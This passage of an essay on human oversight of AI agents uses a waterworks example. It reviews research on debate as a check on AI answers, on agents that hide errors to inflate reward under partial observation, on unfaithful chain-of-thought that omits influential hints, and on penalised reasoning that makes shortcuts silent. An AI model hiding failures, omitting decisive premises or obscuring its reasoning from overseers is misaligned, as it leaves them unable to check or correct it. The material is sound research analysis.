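|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (from earlier work) |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the AI judges less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy.

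Without the quotation tool, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. AI judges did best when they saw only quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can present verified evidence. Debate still needs verifiable disclosure, but it reduces the amount the judge has to check, because each side has a reason to find the passages that hurt the other. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

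Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine kinds of task. In three of them, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read. All but the weakest judge did better with debate than by guessing without the article, but every judge did best by reading the article directly. In the other tasks, where nothing was hidden, debate gave the most relevant judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Debate made them much better at rejecting the wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting the right ones.

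*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. That is a limitation if the goal is to help weak judges assess brilliant arguments, but finding evidence is what an overseer with an evidential gap needs. In the paper's own experiments on code and logic puzzles, where the judge could see everything, a critic helped in three out of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate.

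Most overseers deal with only one agent, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy. Many human errors in consultancy experiments arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second AI reviewer helps only if it can see that evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that feedback from an AI judge that cannot see the source material can be worse than no feedback, and that the damage accumulates. At the waterworks, a second agent would need its own access to the ammonia probe, and the operator would still need a way to tell genuine readings from invented ones.

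### Instruments the agent does not control

The operator could avoid these difficulties with a second probe wired directly to the control room, or with the bottle and test kit. Neither depends on the agent's honesty or on what it chooses to mention. Similarly, someone whose agent manages their savings can read the bank's statement instead of the agent's summary.

The instrument has to be independent in practice. A second display of the same probe's readings would reveal whether the agent misreports them, but not whether the probe is faulty. If the agent can edit a log or switch off a sensor, the overseer cannot rely on it to expose the agent.

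Such checks are also hard to scale. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring will be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. He discusses an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Its owner could easily check the bank balance, but not every message to a supplier or every claim in an advertisement.

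Checking reports at random takes less work than checking every one. An operator who tests one report in ten has an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty lies, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12. Random checks are a good way to decide whether to keep using the agent, but they are less useful for a single decision that nobody can undo. If that decision is whether to close the intake, the operator needs to test the water first.

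### Training on what people can see

Hidden evidence also affects how an agent learns to behave. Developers often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

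In their first example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and then tries to install a package called CUDA. It gains another 10 points if that succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also use a command that hides error messages, but it loses, say, 1 more point if it hides a failure. If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the ordinary command averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points, and the one that hides errors averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3.

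The person judging the agent sees only a log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for −5. A person who thinks these equally likely will value the run at −2, above the −4 they give a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training favours it. Training would stop favouring it only if the person were more than five-sixths sure that such a log concealed a failure.

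Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent leads people to overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and so looks better to them. The definition doesn't require intent.

The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent gets people to underestimate it less but achieves worse results. In the second example, an agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation adds 5 points and leaves no message in the log, while a failure subtracts 1 point and always leaves one. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but people dislike reading it, so a success then adds only 4 points. Installation again succeeds half the time. When the log has no message about NumPy, a suspicious person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent installed it, and a trusting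 person thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to a suspicious person | Apparent value to a trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install it with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Feedback from the suspicious person teaches the agent to produce long logs, which is overjustification. The trusting person always takes a quiet log as a sign of success, so their feedback teaches the agent not to install NumPy at all, since an attempt might visibly fail. This is another case of deceptive inflation. Neither person's feedback leads to the best policy. An agent trained by suspicious overseers might learn to attach far more evidence to its deference queries than anyone needs.

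The theorem of Lang and colleagues says that these two problems are the only possibilities. It assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and that they choose according to their beliefs about what happened, with some random error. Let $J$ be a policy's true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent value, with $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amounts by which people overestimate and underestimate it. Then

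$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse. Its apparent value minus its true value, $\bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$, must then be larger than the best policy's. People must therefore overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

Developers might be able to correct for this if they knew what people could see and what they believed about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases based on the two examples. Ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training that accounted for the person's limited view did in three cases, though the researchers attribute one to luck.

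The correction can fail even with perfect knowledge of the person's beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors. We can therefore infer only an average of how much people value the two kinds of success, and their choices are consistent with an enormous value for success with errors hidden. An agent that learned this value would keep hiding errors. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the range of values that fit the feedback equally well. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about people's beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so the correction works there. But giving people a log that the agent cannot silence would be simpler than finding out what each person believes when they see a quiet log, which the correction requires.

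Debate can also make training more reliable, at least when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because otherwise the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. The judge could read every problem and solution in full, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would help as much if the judge saw only a log.

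### Evidence held only in the weights

Some of what an agent knows isn't in any log or document it could show its overseer. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, as it processes its training data. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may have knowledge of this kind that is hard to cite or verify with any tool. The water agent might say that ammonia from a fertiliser spill usually clears from a river of this size within a day. That estimate may draw on thousands of documents without being stated in any of them, and the agent has no record of which documents contributed.

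The agent can still look for new evidence, such as reports of past spills. These reports may not be what led to its estimate, but the operator can read them, and mainly wants to know whether the estimate is right. But the agent might pick only reports that support its estimate. A second agent searching for exceptions would help, much as the opposing debater did with the stories.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in which neither side had a document to quote. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had to argue from what they had learned in training. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate,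 it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Accuracy after debate was still much lower than the 88% that Khan and colleagues obtained with verified quotations. The questions and judges also differed, so the absence of quotations may explain only part of the gap.

The operator can also test the agent's record. If the agent has given an 80% probability to each of 200 separate claims about rivers, and 160 turned out to be true, its true success rate on such claims is probably between about 74% and 86%. The claims should concern events after the agent's training ended, since otherwise it may have memorised the answers. They should also resemble the claim at hand, because a record built on ordinary days may be a poor guide to an unusual spill. A good record gives the operator a reason to trust the agent, but the operator still cannot tell whether tonight's estimate is one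 of the 20% that turn out wrong.

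## Premises that are never stated

On the night the bearing ran hot, the agent's request didn't mention that the backup main was out of service. The operator could easily have confirmed that the main was out.

The agent may have left out the outage because it assumed that everyone at the waterworks knew about it. If so, it would mention the outage when the operator asked, "Why not wait for the day shift?" But the outage may instead have tipped the agent's decision without entering its account of that decision. The request would look the same on the screen, but the agent might answer the operator's question only by saying that hot bearings sometimes seize.

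### Enthymemes and common ground

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an *enthymeme*. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan, 2021) gives an example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Someone took a horse from a stable at night, and the dog there didn't bark loudly enough to wake the two lads in the loft. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor well. He never states his premise that dogs usually bark at strangers, but readers supply it without noticing.

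Most everyday arguments leave some premises unstated, because stating everything would be tedious. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains when this is safe in *Common Ground* (2002) and earlier work. A claim is in the *common ground* of a conversation when both people accept it, both know that the other accepts it, both know that the other knows this, and so on. Speakers can rely on claims in the common ground without mentioning them. Whatever they assert joins the common ground unless somebody objects.

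Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. Suppose the operator has heard about the outage but doesn't know that the agent reads the maintenance board. The operator might suspect that the agent is counting on the backup main during the two-hour closure, and so refuse a sound request.

Listeners also add things to the common ground without being told them. If a colleague says, "I have to pick up my sister," you accept that they have a sister. Similarly, a request to close the intake "tonight, without waiting for the day shift" presupposes that waiting would be worse, and a trusting operator may accept this without asking why. A missing premise can therefore lead an operator to approve a request without understanding the reasons for it as easily as to refuse one by mistake.

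*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people check that they have understood each other. They keep checking until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. Evidence of understanding may be a nod, an "uh-huh" or a reply that makes sense. How easily people can get this evidence depends on the medium. Someone speaking face to face sees a puzzled look immediately, but a letter writer has to wait for a reply.

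By this standard, a permission prompt is a poor medium. The agent can't tell whether an operator who approved a request understood it or didn't read it, and it can't learn from a refusal what was unclear. A box for questions would help operators who notice that something is missing. But the operator on the night of the hot bearing wouldn't have used it, because the case for waiting looked complete.

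### Tapping out a tune

Speakers are poor judges of what their listeners are missing. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs. The listeners recognised three out of 120, or 2.5%.

The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads and find it hard to imagine hearing only a series of knocks, as the listener does.

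Taps convey much less than sentences do, so the listeners' 2.5% success rate is a poor guide to how often written explanations fail. The tappers' forecast is more relevant, because they heard the same taps as the listeners and still overestimated the listeners' success by a factor of twenty. A developer could make a similar comparison by having an agent predict how many operators could correctly answer "What happens if we wait?" after reading its request, and then asking the operators.

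### Why an agent can't state everything

An agent could try to avoid the problem by stating every premise. Lewis Carroll's tortoise puzzle, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this can't work. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise first asks him to write down another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but then asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, a thousand and one by the Tortoise's count.

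Readers usually take the lesson to be that premises don't produce a conclusion by themselves. The listener has to make the inference, and adding another sentence can't replace that step. Even someone writing a formal proof, which comes closest to stating everything, has to apply the rules of inference as well as list them.

Stating every premise is also impractical. The request to close the intake rests on many premises, including that the thermometer works, that the repair crew will turn up, and that the reservoir isn't leaking. If any of these were false, closing the intake might be a mistake. But if the request listed them all, the operator would have trouble finding the one they need.

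The agent should therefore state the premises that the overseer might not hold and that would change the verdict. Suppose a seized pump would cost $20,000, and there is a 5% chance that the operator will refuse because they don't know about the outage. Failing to mention the outage then costs $1,000 on average, while reading one more sentence takes a few seconds. The same calculation would also favour mentioning many less likely misunderstandings, but the operator's attention is limited, and the fortieth assumption on a list makes them less likely to take in the other thirty-nine. It would be sensible for the agent to rank its premises by the expected cost of omitting them and state only the first few. If agents misjudge their listeners as badly as Newton's tappers did, they will greatly underestimate the chance that the operator is missing a premise.

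### Programs that supply the missing premise

When an agent leaves out a premise, another program might be able to infer it. In early work on this, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a language model on short stories to supply the step between two events, then asked it for the missing premises in arguments. On three sets of arguments, people judged 58%, 66% and 56% of its suggestions plausible.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, add a test of whether the completed argument is valid. They give a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, a premise and a claim, and ask for one, two or three short steps that lead from one to the other. Other software turns each sentence into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether all the premises could be true while the claim is false, and if they couldn't, the argument is valid.

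Under strict logic, almost every argument in ordinary language would fail, because statements like "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" count as unrelated. So before using the solver, Feng and Hunter use embeddings to compare the meanings of the parts of each formula. The tiger statements get a similarity score of 0.85, above the 0.6 threshold used in that example, so the solver treats them as the same statement.

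The system was tested on short stories and arguments. In one story, Jane, a professor who teaches piano, spent the morning drinking coffee and reading a book. The missing step is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the percentage of the 250 items of each kind for which the solver correctly found that the claim followed.

| Premises added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
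| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| One written by a person | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated steps completed far more of the arguments than the human-written premises did. Part of the reason may be that the language model was given the claim and had to write a chain leading to it, whereas people tend to write premises that leave further steps unstated. As the first row shows, the solver accepted about half of the stories with nothing added, so its matching must be rather loose. Longer chains also give it more text to match. To guard against this, Feng and Hunter ran tests that included chains leading away from the claim, and three steps still gave the highest accuracy.

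In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), the language model is also told in advance whether the premise supports the claim or counts against it, and writes steps to fit. The test set had 420 pairs of statements, split equally among support, contradiction and no relation, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The system identified the relation in 42.6% of cases without any added premises, in about 51% with one, and in 55.5% with the first four steps of a longer chain. Because the language model had been told the answer for the supporting and contradicting pairs, these figures show how often the system can build a logical case for a relation that somebody else has identified, not how well it can judge an unfamiliar argument.

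### Completing an argument in the wrong way

One argument in the follow-up is that landfills produce a lot of odour, so they are a bad way to handle our trash. When prompted for a single premise, the language model generated the claim that odour is a negative environmental impact. When prompted for a chain, it generated a longer explanation, in which odour is a sign of poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health. Both versions support the conclusion, but the person who made the argument may not have had either in mind and may simply dislike the smell.

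Logic alone can't settle which version is right. Feng and Hunter's simplest example is "The forecast is for rain, so you should take an umbrella." Write *r* for the forecast, *u* for the advice, *p* for the added premise and ⊢ for "logically implies". Then

$$\{r, p\} \vdash u \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p \vdash (r \to u)$$

So the added premise only has to imply "if the forecast is for rain, you should take an umbrella". That sentence passes the solver's test by itself, but like the Tortoise's C, it only states that the argument works. "You should always carry an umbrella" also passes, although it makes the forecast irrelevant. It matters which premise the speaker holds, because someone who believes the second would give the same advice on a sunny day.

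Comparing the generated premises with human-written ones doesn't solve this. One argument in the test sets that Chakrabarty and colleagues used is that deaf students need more specialised education, so states need special schools for them. The human-written premise is that parents can't always enrol their children in private schools for the deaf, while the model's is that ordinary schools don't serve deaf students well. Both are plausible, but annotators wrote the human premises, so even those may not be what the original speaker had in mind.

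An overseer who relies on a program's reconstruction of an unstated premise could be badly misled. Suppose the program completes the agent's request with "a hot bearing can seize within hours". The operator checks the manual, finds that this type usually lasts for days, and refuses. The added premise makes the agent's argument valid, but it is the wrong one for the operator to check. It would be better to use the program to find where a premise is missing, and then ask the agent to supply it.

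### Reasons that don't appear in the reasoning

Asking the agent works only if its answer is *faithful*, meaning that it gives the considerations that actually produced the decision. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like a record of how the model decided, so several groups have tested whether it is complete.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic devised the best-known test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model chose B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1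 in 39%.

Models tended to write longer chains of thought when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and following it earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six training setups it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

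*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the main test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models admitted using the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| What the hint said about the suggested answer | Times a model switched to it | Hint admitted |
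|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. This is encouraging for catching misconduct, but models may be less likely to state an ordinary premise like the outage. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

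These percentages are rough. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test counted more things as an admission. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the rates differed by 30.6 percentage points.

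Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Another hint, which only moved the suggested answer to first place, was followed by 186 switches in nearly 6,000 attempts. If about as many of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, the hint had no influence to mention in those cases, and the true rate of mentioning it would be nearer 50% than 35.5%. Even at that rate, the models often left out a hint that had changed their answer.

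### Mentioned in the reasoning, missing from the answer

An overseer usually reads the agent's request but not the thousands of words of reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the answer suggested by a hint. A program searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

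| Where the words appeared | Percentage of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B used them in its reasoning but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The search words included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by accident in a long text than in a short one. A chain of thought may also mention a hint only to dismiss it. And answers to four-option questions normally leave out the reasons, although a short request for permission leaves things out in much the same way. If the premise appears in the reasoning, a program could find it there and copy it into the request. The operator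 would then lack the premise only when it appeared in neither place.

### When the model has to write it down

The hints in these experiments were very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR tried clues that took several steps to decode. Models could rarely decode them without writing the steps down, and their chains of thought revealed the clue almost every time.

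Written reasoning is therefore most informative when the model needs it to get the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile. An elaborate plan to deceive the operator would probably leave traces in the agent's written reasoning. But the outage is a single fact, and using it takes no more reasoning than using a hint about a letter, so a long and otherwise accurate chain of thought could easily omit it.

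Models may also leave things out of their reasoning on purpose, if they are able to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that models were generally bad at controlling what they wrote there. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control. Models may also come to need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improving a model's basic ability to predict text let it solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

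### Penalising what the reasoning says

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Developers who see a model planning to cheat in its chain of thought might be tempted to penalise such writing deliberately.

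Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

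If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent, there were 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought the training was working. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often.

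Google takes this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy avoids one way of teaching a model to hide its premises, but penalising only the final output can have the same effect. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports early experiments in simple environments where a model penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in its output stopped mentioning it in its reasoning as well.

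This is a problem for agents that learn from their overseers' decisions. Suppose operators tend to refuse requests that mention overdue maintenance, because approving them means extra paperwork. Training on those decisions would penalise the agent for mentioning maintenance, and the subject might disappear from its reasoning too. To avoid this, the developer would have to reward requests that help operators decide correctly, and a record of approvals doesn't show which requests do.

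Developers could also reward openness directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. The result is promising, but a chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, "The bearing is hot, so we should close the intake tonight" predicts the agent's request very well, even if the agent is making the request for a different reason.

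### Listing assumptions and questioning them

The simplest remedy is to require a short list of assumptions with every request. This may well be enough if the agent left out the outage because it seemed obvious. Each assumption is probably best worded as a condition that would change the agent's advice, such as "I would wait for the day shift if the backup main were working." This gives the operator something to check and explains why it matters.

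The list of assumptions is much less reliable when the agent's explanations are unfaithful. A model that can write a long chain of thought without mentioning the hint that changed its answer can also leave that hint off the list. The operator may even be worse off with the list than without it, because a list of five assumptions looks complete.

A second model could question the agent before the request reaches the operator, but it would need to notice what is missing and say so. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lack a necessary premise. Most suspected the problem very early in their reasoning but seldom stopped and declined to answer, and kept going back over the question and its definitions. The second model should therefore have explicit instructions to report missing premises, and no other task that it could try to finish instead.

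False alarms are another difficulty. In one test from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models reviewed their own earlier reasoning in a separate session, looking for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had answered 69 questions, and people had confirmed a serious error of this kind in its reasoning on 13 of them. It caught all 13 but also flagged 40 others, so about three-quarters of its alarms were false. An operator would soon learn to ignore them. It would be better for the reviewer to question the agent and pass on only the answers that could change the operator's decision.

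The reviewer should also start with only what the operator knows. A copy of the agent that has read the same maintenance records might fill in the missing information about the outage and find the request clear. A reviewer that sees only the operator's screens and the request would conclude, as the operator did, that the repair could wait. Its disagreement with the agent would be a sign that the request leaves something out.

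If the agent doesn't give the right answer when asked, developers can use a method that doesn't rely on its account of itself. As with the planted hints, they rerun the agent on the same situation with one fact changed. If it asks to close the intake when the backup main is down but agrees to wait when the main is working, the outage is driving its decision.

Someone still has to choose which facts to change. Testing 200 facts one at a time takes 200 reruns, but this can miss a premise when either of two facts is enough to produce the decision. Testing every pair would take another 19,900 reruns. Programs like Feng and Hunter's could shorten the search by suggesting which premises would complete the agent's argument, and reruns would then show whether any of them affected the decision.

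## A proof with nothing hidden that people still do not understand

An agent at a waterworks can't state every premise behind a request, but a mathematician can come much closer by writing a proof that a computer checks line by line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. Anyone can inspect the whole proof, but mathematicians can't yet explain why it works, so it is a hard test of the three gaps.

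The Riemann hypothesis (1859) states that every input at which the *zeta function* equals zero has real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it limits how much the frequency of prime numbers can differ from what is expected. *Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step.

### How people checked the proof

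Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released Lean code instead of a traditional paper. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, or *modules*. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, with instructions for checking it.

Eight days before the release, a blog post for mathematicians, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), had set out four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts check.)

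1. *Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same.
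4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

An independent audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), found that the theorem depends on only three axioms, all standard in Mathlib. This is strong evidence that nobody added the conclusion as an assumption.

The checkers could have bugs, and in 2026 people found several, including some in Lean's own checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he has seen no agent try this without being asked. He therefore built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false statement, assuming set theory is sound. In Sutherland's run, it accepted the Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes.

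This leaves no evidential gap, because anyone with a large enough computer can inspect and test the whole argument. It also leaves no premise gap inside the proof, because Lean rejects any step that relies on something unstated.

### The lines a person still has to read

A checker can confirm that the code proves the theorem it states, but a person has to judge whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Xena shows how this judgment can go wrong with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean version says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false, even though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

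Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis says that, for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to show what each is for. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) is zero but the real part of −2 isn't ½.

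David Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left out the third condition, and two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), built the function in a way that happens to give it a value of about −0.977 there. If that value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been trivially false. Since it isn't 0, the condition is unnecessary.

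Alpöge's release proves five theorems, including a generalised form of the hypothesis, and stating all five takes only about twenty lines. Other formal statements are much harder to check. According to Xena, a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

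The premise that a formal statement means what people think it means always lies outside the formal proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts could settle this by reading a few lines.

### Missing concepts or sheer length?

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". But mathematicians do know the outline of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three steps:

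1. A certain weighted count of the primes up to *x* never exceeds its expected value by much more than the square root of *x*, at least throughout some stretches arbitrarily far along the number line.
2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would be incompatible with this limit, so there are none.
3. The non-trivial zeros are placed symmetrically about the line where the real part is ½. Since none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left.

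Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. The difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √*x* *theta lifts*. These operations turn one highly symmetric function into another.

People may struggle to understand the proof because they lack the concepts that would make sense of its first step. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao expected this in March 2026. He said the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before.

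Early readings don't support the first of these possibilities. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the argument depends on a new type of mathematics. He used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to using 12 fields evenly, and the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. This is weak evidence, because the software assigned steps by the names of files and results, and Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect the proof to contain new ideas.

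Even if mathematicians collectively have every concept the proof uses, a single reader may not. Alpöge himself has little mastery of one of the areas involved. So whether the gap is conceptual depends on whether the overseer is one number theorist or the whole profession.

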